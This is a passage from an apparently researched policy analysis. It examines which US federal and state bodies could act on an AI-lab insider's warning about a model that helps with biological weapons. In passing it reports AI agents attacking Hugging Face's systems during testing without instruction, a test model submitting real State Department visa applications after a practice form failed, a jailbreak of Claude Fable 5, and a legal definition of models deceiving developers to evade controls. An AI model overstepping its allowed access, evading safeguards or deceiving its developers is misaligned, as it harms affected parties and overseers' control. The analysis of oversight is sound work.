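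### What an insider would have to allege at the FTC

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A company deceives when what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

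In version A the engineer can allege deception, since her company has published a denial and she has the test result that contradicts it. The company might reply that the denial made no difference to people who buy a chatbot to write emails, because they don't consider what it knows about pathogens. But the FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers, and the company would have to overcome that presumption.

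Under Version B, she has two weaker arguments. One is that the safety report is a half-truth. If the report says that testers examined biological risks and implies that they were satisfied, leaving out the result may well mislead readers. If it only lists the kinds of test the company ran, her complaint is much weaker.

The other argument is that releasing the model would be unfair, whatever the company has said about it. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument against a company whose website let fraudsters create cheques on other people's bank accounts. The court held the company liable although strangers had committed the fraud. The FTC has also sued companies for failing to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports, and criminals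 usually cause the direct harm in those cases too. But *Neovi* followed years of actual fraud, while the engineer's model has not yet hurt anyone.

The FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction against a company that is violating the FTC Act or is about to. That could in principle delay a release, but the agency's lawyers would have two weeks to understand the engineer's file and persuade a judge to accept an unfairness theory that no court has applied to an AI model. The FTC takes complaints from anyone, but it pays no rewards to whistleblowers, and the FTC Act doesn't protect them from being fired.

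### What the FTC's chairman wants

Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the FTC since January 2025, was until recently sceptical of cases like version B. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes his 2024 dissent from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. He thought that penalising a developer because customers might misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the FTC's authority and discourage innovation.

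The White House later adopted much the same view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review investigations opened under Biden for theories of liability that unduly burdened AI innovation. The plan also told it to review its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that imposed such a burden. By the end of 2025 the FTC had cancelled the Rytr order, concluding that the original case did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and unduly burdened AI.

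Rytr was a small company, but the reasoning matters a great deal for the engineer because her model is also a general-purpose tool that a customer could misuse. A company lawyer would surely quote Ferguson's dissent to him. He could answer that fake reviews are a nuisance, while a biological weapon could kill thousands of people who never used the product. The legal test allows for that distinction because it weighs the size of the injury against the benefits. The likelihood of the injury also matters under the test, and the engineer and her managers would probably disagree about it.

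By September 2026 Ferguson was talking differently about developers. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he said that people who instruct AI agents should be held responsible for the harm the agents do, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He objected to describing agents as having wills of their own and claimed that audit trails had shown them carrying out instructions. He wanted to use existing law and suggested that the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

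Ferguson's account makes blame easier to assign, but it may not describe what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since the testers had not asked for an attack on that company. CAISI's October guidance on control incidents assumes that agents sometimes act without instructions.

His position is also hard to apply to the engineer's case. It covers a developer whose own agents break into someone else's systems during a test, whereas in her case the harmful instructions would come from a customer, as they did with Rytr. The idea about data breaches fits better because it would punish a company for keeping quiet, but a bad test result is not yet an incident.

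### The FTC inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI might pose to consumers. The inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, along with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, which carried the Reuters report, calls it the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened the inquiry over the summer. The official said that Ferguson was concerned about the companies before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the attack had made the matter more urgent.

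The agency then moved fairly quickly:

- On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that they asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that demands to outside AI organisations would follow.
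- On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not say whether OpenAI was among them.
- By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

The FTC's use of civil investigative demands suggests that it is considering a lawsuit, because these demands collect evidence about possible violations of law. It could have used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a general study. In January 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, used that power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies about their partnerships. Under Ferguson, the FTC used it on 28 October 2026 to order nine companies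 to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (National Law Review, *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*).

An open investigation helps the engineer if her company has received a demand. In version A, the FTC's lawyers could compare her test results with the marketing materials they would already have requested. In version B, she has no violation to report, but the demand may create one. If it covers testing of safeguards and the company deliberately withholds her result, the company may be obstructing a federal investigation. The documents requested in October concern past incidents and existing safeguards, however, so they might not include a result from a later model.

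Infobae reports that Anthropic, in its application to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what the FTC will do, but it shows that an agency with no AI statute can worry a frontier developer.

The inquiry's future depends heavily on the White House. The FTC normally has five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Trump fired both Democrats in March 2025, and only Ferguson and one colleague voted on the October pricing orders. Ferguson also co-chairs the SI Force, the White House group set up that month, and the FTC has proposed a policy statement on preempting state AI laws. If the president decided that the inquiry was hurting American companies, the remaining commissioners would probably not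 object publicly.

### The SEC and statements to investors

The SEC protects investors, so an insider who goes to the agency has to allege that a company misled the people who buy its shares. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, prohibits false statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. It also prohibits leaving out such a fact when the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. To violate the rule, the speaker must have known that the statement was misleading or, in most courts, have been reckless about it.

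The rule covers private companies too, as the SEC showed in 2018 when it charged the blood-testing company Theranos with deceiving investors. But a case is easier to bring against a listed company, because it files regular reports and its statements can move its share price every day. Several frontier developers are now listed or belong to listed companies. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have long been listed, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have listed its shares.

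Version A fits the rule well if the company is listed. Investors would probably want to know that a product about to go on sale helps people make biological weapons, since a scandal, a lawsuit or a government order could be very costly. They would read the opposite in the false safety report. An investigator would still have to show that someone responsible for the report knew about the result. The engineer can help, because her managers have seen it.

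In version B, the SEC is limited by *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, though a half-truth does. The engineer's case would therefore depend on how much her company's general description of the tests implied about their results. It would be stronger during a share offering, because a company's registration documents must disclose certain risks, and leaving out a required fact can be illegal even if the document is not otherwise misleading.

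A company's promise is harder for an insider to use than a denial. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If an insider at a company that had made such a promise had a memo showing that executives released a model over their testers' objections to meet a deadline, the memo would be worth sending to the SEC. But the company would say the executives really were confident, and courts often dismiss general assurances as too vague for an investor to rely on.

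The SEC offers insiders much more than the FTC does. Since 2010 it has had to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. They can report anonymously through a lawyer and sue an employer who punishes them for reporting. Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, over agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. A 2024 complaint accused OpenAI of breaking the same rule.

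For the engineer, the programme solves the problem of her nondisclosure agreement, and probably the trade-secret problem, as long as she reasonably suspects a securities violation. A stock listing also creates new legal risks for her. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. An employee who sold shares while knowing about an unpublished result that would lower the price could face an insider-trading case.

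The SEC's leaders have supported cases over false claims about AI while trying to reduce the burden on companies that raise money. In February 2025 the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a unit for cyber and emerging technologies and put fraud involving AI first on its list of priorities. He said the unit would also help innovation by pursuing people who misuse new technology. Paul Atkins, who became chairman that April, has promised to concentrate enforcement on fraud, and wants more companies to go public and fewer disclosure requirements for them. Given those priorities, version A looks like a case the SEC could take, while version B looks like the sort of disclosure dispute Atkins wants fewer of. Even a successful case would end in penalties and corrected statements, since the SEC has no power to hold back a model.

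### The Justice Department and insiders at federal contractors

Federal prosecutors can charge a company or its executives with wire fraud if they lied to obtain money or property. In version A, this would apply if executives approved the false report to win customers or investors. The case would be harder to prove than the FTC's because prosecutors would have to show intent to defraud beyond a reasonable doubt. In version B, the report contains no outright false statement, so prosecutors would have to convince a jury that it was a deliberate half-truth.

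The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. It doesn't help the engineer, since nobody has broken into a computer, and it also fits poorly the case of an employee who had seen the attack on Hugging Face coming. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws were poorly equipped for AI agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for, as Stanciuc (2026) relays in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. These warnings are in tension with the administration's stated approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing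 liability law works better than new rules.

The False Claims Act gives insiders the most independence from officials. It punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, and it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. She files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over. If it declines, she can usually continue the case alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and she receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Act also protects employees and contractors from retaliation.

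To use the False Claims Act, the engineer would have to work for a company that sells to the government. Many frontier developers do, and Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In version A she could allege that the company sold an agency the model while vouching for it with a false safety report, but she would also have to show that the lie was important to the government's decision to pay. Version B depends on the contract. If the contract required the company to report dangerous test results and the company asked for payment without doing so, its silence could count as fraud under the Supreme Court's decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If the contract had no such term, she would have no claim. An agency could therefore give contractors' employees a legal route for version B by adding a reporting clause to its contracts, without a new statute.

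This has worked for a technical insider. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with software vulnerabilities and misrepresented their security. A former Illumina director had brought the suit, and her share was $1.9 million. The government said that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities, a principle that could help someone warning of a harm that hasn't happened. But suits under the Act often take years, so the engineer's suit would not affect a release in two weeks.

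Elected leaders also have much influence over how an old law like the Act is used. In May 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, announced that the Justice Department would use it against universities and other recipients of federal money whose diversity programmes broke civil rights law, and encouraged private people to sue. Congress had not changed the Act. If the department wanted to hear from AI evaluators, it could issue a similar invitation to them. Its AI unit, the DOJ-SITF, dates only from October 2026.

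### Why a lie is easier to punish than a danger

All of these agencies have a stronger basis for acting in version A, because they can compare the company's statements with its own test results. In version B, somebody has to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and Congress has not set that limit for the FTC, the SEC or the Justice Department.

This gives companies a reason to publish less about their tests, because investigators then have less to contradict. Voluntary promises can reduce this problem. In Zweifel-Keegan's view, the FTC can enforce commitments like the ones six companies made at the White House on 29 September. If the engineer's company had promised strong internal controls and then let a manager overrule them, she could report a broken public promise even though its safety report was accurate. She might still lose, because "internal controls" is vague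 enough for the company to argue that it kept its promise.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The administration has already acted against a model without accusing its developer of lying. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a government directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards removed. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

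A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive under its export control powers, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The article calls the directive the first known use of those powers on a particular frontier model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly informed Anthropic himself (*US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access*).

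The reason is less certain, because the letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without such a technique. Anthropic has an obvious interest in having that account believed. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* says that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly helped raise the matter with officials, and that discussions reached the Treasury secretary. Anthropic was then reportedly asked to fix the problem and disputed how serious it was.

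This case closely resembles version B. A customer could get past a model's safeguards with the right technique, the company thought the release was acceptable, and its public statements were not the issue. The government stopped the model within three days of launch, far faster than the FTC could have gone to court. Because export controls also cover access by foreign employees, Commerce could probably also restrict a model before its release. The case is evidence against the claim that no federal official can hold back a dangerous model.

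Export controls are still a poor route for an insider. They govern who may have access to a technology, so a company able to check its users' nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. Commerce has no established way to receive such a warning from an employee, and an evaluation engineer can't usually get a message to the Treasury secretary, as the head of Amazon apparently could. It is also unclear whether the decision was sound. If Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, the government shut down a widely used product over trivial flaws. Officials never published evidence contradicting Anthropic's description.

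### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government has also used its power over a developer to oppose safety limits. In early 2026, while negotiating with the Pentagon over the use of Claude, Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with the company.

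The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology worked. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different law. The majority said the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. It accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the label depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to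 keep removing Claude from its systems.

Once the president and the defence secretary wanted to act, their officials found legal tools within weeks, including one they had not been expected to use against an American company, and did not first have to ask Congress for a new power over AI developers. That holds even if, as defenders of the administration can fairly say, a military buyer should decide how to use what it buys and this was a contract dispute that got out of hand. The FTC and the SEC have had most of their powers for decades, and whether they use them for safety will depend on similar instructions.

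The response to an insider's warning may also depend on which company she works for. A warning about a developer already in a dispute with the administration might get quick attention, perhaps from officials who care more about the dispute than the model. Anthropic told investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. An engineer at a company with better relations in Washington could wait much longer for an answer from the same office about the same test result.

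## The president's stated policy and the task forces of autumn 2026

Whether the FTC, the SEC or the Justice Department uses its powers against a frontier developer depends heavily on what the president wants. In autumn 2026 Donald Trump and the officials he put in charge of AI explained their policy several times and set up two new bodies, the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) and the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force (DOJ-SITF).

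### The case against new rules

Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the concern, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that he has also ruled out federal regulation of AI, which some industry leaders had asked for.

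His officials make a more careful case. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and SEC chair from 2017 to 2020, said on CNBC on 30 September that the country already had consumer-protection and product-liability laws, a Justice Department and other agencies that could address the harms AI causes. He rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing the technology (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). A few days later he argued in an interview that leading in AI protects the country. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries," he said (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Presumably he meant that a country with the strongest models can find its own weaknesses before an enemy does. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel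 office, made a similar point on 12 October, saying there was no "magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries if America slowed down (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

This is a reasonable argument against slowing the whole industry, but it applies much less to the engineer, who wants officials to look at one model before its release. A delay of a few weeks would hardly threaten the country's lead. A defender of the policy could reply that officials who can delay one release will delay many, and that companies would soon have to plan around them. That would be a good reason to limit that power carefully, but it does not settle what to do about her test result.

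The claim that existing law is enough is also more plausible after a harm than before one. Product liability lets injured people sue for compensation, mostly under state law. The prospect of a huge judgment may well make a company more careful, but an official who received the engineer's warning would have nothing to enforce under product liability law. An attack with a biological weapon could also do more damage than any company could pay for.

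Clayton compared AI with aviation and finance, where he said the government had promoted both the industry and its safety. Both industries are closely supervised. An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it carries passengers, and the agency can ground it afterwards. The agency also pays NASA to run a confidential system for pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers to report safety problems. In finance, Clayton has pointed to the Federal Reserve and the SEC working out risk models with companies, but Federal Reserve examiners can inspect a bank whether or not it agrees. Under Clayton, the SEC announced an award of more than $114 million to a single whistleblower. If the government treated AI as it treats aviation, the engineer would have a confidential channel and an agency that could hold back the product.

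### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative to regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

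iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, an article on a Czech news site, lists the four commitments. Each company promised to:

- adopt robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do;
- set up internal teams to do this work;
- work with independent outside auditors;
- form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the last layer as a review by each company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and to work on keeping their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".

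Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The accord appears to have no legal force of its own, though the FTC might treat a broken promise as deception. When the SI Force began, El Cronista noted that nothing published gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

By early December, company representatives had met government officials to discuss the next steps. According to iDNES.cz, the companies had committed to creating the internal teams and hiring the auditors by the end of 2026. They wanted the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they were complying.

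An outside auditor could help the engineer. Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether a model works as its designers intended, and one that explains how to make a biological weapon once a user gets around its safeguards clearly does not. If the auditor asked to see every dangerous test result, her managers would have to hand hers over or hide it. But the company hires the auditor, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to tell the government what the auditor finds. Kupor has suggested having auditors report to company boards while officials can still check compliance and pursue enforcement, which would be considerably stronger than the accord as signed.

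### The executive order of the same day

Hours after the lunch at which the executives signed, Trump issued an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged, and for now it keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress (Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*).

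The order gives no agency new power over developers. Its opening section, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints, explains the new name by the technology's "limitless opportunities" and doesn't mention a danger. Nothing in that section encourages officials to investigate developers, though an order about terminology is weak evidence of policy. The same article cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, so a president who encouraged such investigations would probably have public support.

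### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the SI Force on social media on 4 October. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers.

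The force works under a charter that the Wall Street Journal and POLITICO obtained. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of POLITICO's reporting, the force is to find ways for government and industry to prepare for and respond to threats. Its subjects include finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with particular attention to biosecurity and the water supply. It must report on risks, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The report is due within 120 days of the announcement, by about 1 February 2027. The force also lasts 120 days, unless Wiles extends it or hands its work to another agency.

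The charter task that matters most to an insider is a review of how agencies learn about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other system failures", in Townhall's summary. The engineer has found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, so the SI Force's review could cover her finding, which CAISI's October guidance left out. Biosecurity is also on the force's list of subjects.

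The force is also to consider whether the law should require developers to notify the government of such events, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This could matter more for version B, in which the company has published nothing false, than anything else the administration has proposed. If developers had to report jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, her company would be breaking the law by staying silent, as it would have been under a working version of Biden's reporting rule. The effect would depend largely on whether the duty covered flaws a company finds in its own tests before release or only those that outsiders exploit afterwards.

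Congress could create that duty by statute. The charter also allows recommendations for using existing government powers, and section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if still in force, is an obvious candidate.

### What the force has done since October

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real one on a government website. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the SI Force responded by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Super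 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the accompanying warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted its charter and put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. It also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk:

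- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- model control and accountability.

*Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState, reported that Clayton told CNBC the meeting had produced a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord and staying in dialogue with the companies.

He was blunter in a television interview on 17 October, saying, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat." He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The task force was also considering mandatory incident reporting, he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

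As far as public accounts show, the task force had not published a finished reporting process by early December. Its most visible activity since October has been the talks with companies over the accord. Hoefer thinks even shared incident reports would make AI harms easier to deal with, because everyone would work from the same facts. The reports would also help an investigator check an insider's story, if the company had reported the incident.

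### What the Justice Department's memorandum covers

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the DOJ-SITF in a memorandum of 13 October 2026, which the department made public on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes its six functions at length. In plainer words, the task force will:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
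- keep its investigations and cases from getting in each other's way;
- recommend enforcement priorities that preserve public safety and prevent misuse;
- act as the department's main contact with the SI Force and, as needed, other agencies;
- take over the AI Litigation Task Force, the unit that challenged state AI laws, and coordinate civil suits the department brings over AI;
- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

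The memorandum is directed against foreign states and those they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". Frontier developers are corporate actors, so the text doesn't exempt them.

Version A probably falls within the memorandum, because the first function covers all of the department's enforcement "involving SI", and a fraud case over a false safety report would surely qualify. The fit is imperfect, since Blanche wrote of protecting against the "misuse" of AI by these groups, and the engineer's company is lying about its model, which is not quite the same as misusing it. If the engineer sued under the False Claims Act, the task force would probably also have a say in whether the department took over the case.

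Version B mostly falls outside the memorandum. The company has committed no fraud that anyone can easily prove, and releasing a dangerous model is not in itself "other unlawful conduct". A customer who later used the model to build a biological weapon would be committing a serious federal crime that the memorandum easily covers, but by then the insider's warning would have come too late. The strongest argument for including version B is the function that mentions public safety, but that function lets the task force recommend which cases prosecutors should pursue first and doesn't make anything illegal.

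The memorandum may also affect how quickly prosecutors move. If the task force asks, they should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges or settle. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the process should not slow cases down, and prosecutors can skip it if they face an imminent threat to public safety or might lose evidence. A release two weeks away could meet that exception. The National Law Review still expects the extra step to slow investigations, and notes that it gives companies' lawyers somewhere besides the local prosecutor's office to make their case.

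### Police, coordinators or protectors of the industry

The best evidence that these bodies have a mandate to act against a leading developer is Clayton's account of what he told Anthropic, in which officials learned of a problem, decided that the company was responsible and gave it instructions. Kupor promised that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the DOJ-SITF, says the department plans to press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave. The SI Force also includes people with legal power, above all Ferguson, whose FTC has already demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

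But Anthropic had reported the visa applications itself, and the force does not appear to have penalised the company. No statute gives the SI Force power to require anything of a company. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise. These criticisms underrate informal pressure, since Anthropic, which lost Claude Fable 5 for a time in June, has good reason to cooperate with Clayton. That pressure depends on his remaining interested, however, and his force may expire in February.

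The founding documents mostly describe coordination. Trump gave the SI Force the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government", and at least three of the DOJ-SITF's six functions organise work that prosecutors already do. This has some value for an insider, because an FTC lawyer who received the engineer's file would now know whom to call at the Pentagon and the Justice Department, and might get technical help much sooner.

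There is also good evidence that the bodies exist partly to protect the industry. Trump's announcement put American leadership before any danger. Blanche's memorandum relies on a presidential instruction that this leadership "be safeguarded against compromise", and the last function it lists is opposing burdensome rules. The unit his task force absorbed was set up on the principle that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). In November Blanche said the task force would ensure that critical AI technologies "are not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (MeriTalk, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*), which implies that a developer is more likely to be the victim than the suspect.

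Four people in the technology sector told POLITICO that the industry had received no broad notice of the SI Force before Trump announced it, and some of its largest companies had wanted binding federal rules that he refused to support.

The powers these officials have received so far are best described as coordination. They also seem to have political backing to respond when a model has already caused trouble outside the company, especially by breaking into someone's computers. Clayton's toughest remarks all concern such cases. He made them in interviews, while the warnings against overregulation are in the charter and the memorandum. None of the officials has claimed a mandate to delay a release because a company's own tests look alarming. In the 17 October interview, Clayton said he wanted the government to be informed while "not holding people back".

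### Whether either body wants to hear from employees

Neither body has publicly invited reports from developers' employees. Trump's announcement said the SI Force would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, but it didn't list the people who work at those companies. Michael is designing a process for companies to report incidents. Weiss has said that the Justice Department wants to strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks, but he didn't say whether that includes reports from staff.

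The engineer could still approach a member agency. The FBI belongs to the DOJ-SITF, takes tips from anyone and has specialists in weapons of mass destruction in its field offices. These specialists would probably understand why her result matters, and might want to know which prompts to look for when investigating a suspect. In version A she might also qualify for a Justice Department pilot programme that pays people who report certain corporate crimes, which since May 2025 have included fraud against federal programmes. The inspector general in Clayton's office hears complaints from intelligence employees and contractors, but only about intelligence work.

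The DOJ-SITF could help employees through the guidance it is supposed to write on companies' compliance measures. The department's general guidance already tells prosecutors to ask whether a company has a confidential way for staff to report misconduct and protects those who use it. Guidance for AI developers could tell prosecutors to ask whether evaluators can take a dangerous result to the board or to the government. Companies would have a reason to comply, because prosecutors consider such measures when they decide whether to bring charges. But the guidance would matter only to a company that feared prosecution, and the company in version B has little reason to fear it.

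As a simpler option, Michael could add a confidential form for employees to his reporting process without asking Congress. The form would give the engineer a named official to write to, but in version B only Congress could protect her from a federal trade-secret claim.

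## State bodies that can receive and act on a warning

The federal task forces have not invited warnings from insiders, but California and Illinois have named state offices that can receive them from employees of frontier developers. New York has created an office to oversee the developers and relies on an older whistleblower law to protect people who contact the office. Connecticut protects some of the developers' employees, but the part of its law on frontier models does not regulate how companies test or release those models.

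These laws also affect version B of the engineer's case, in which the company has left her result out of its safety report. California already requires large developers to publish summaries of their test results, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027.

### Who can report under SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's order. It places most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

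The whistleblower chapter covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
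- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk.

The engineer almost certainly qualifies because she tests whether models can help with biological weapons. A colleague who maintains the company's servers and finds her results in a shared folder probably doesn't. The definition also doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

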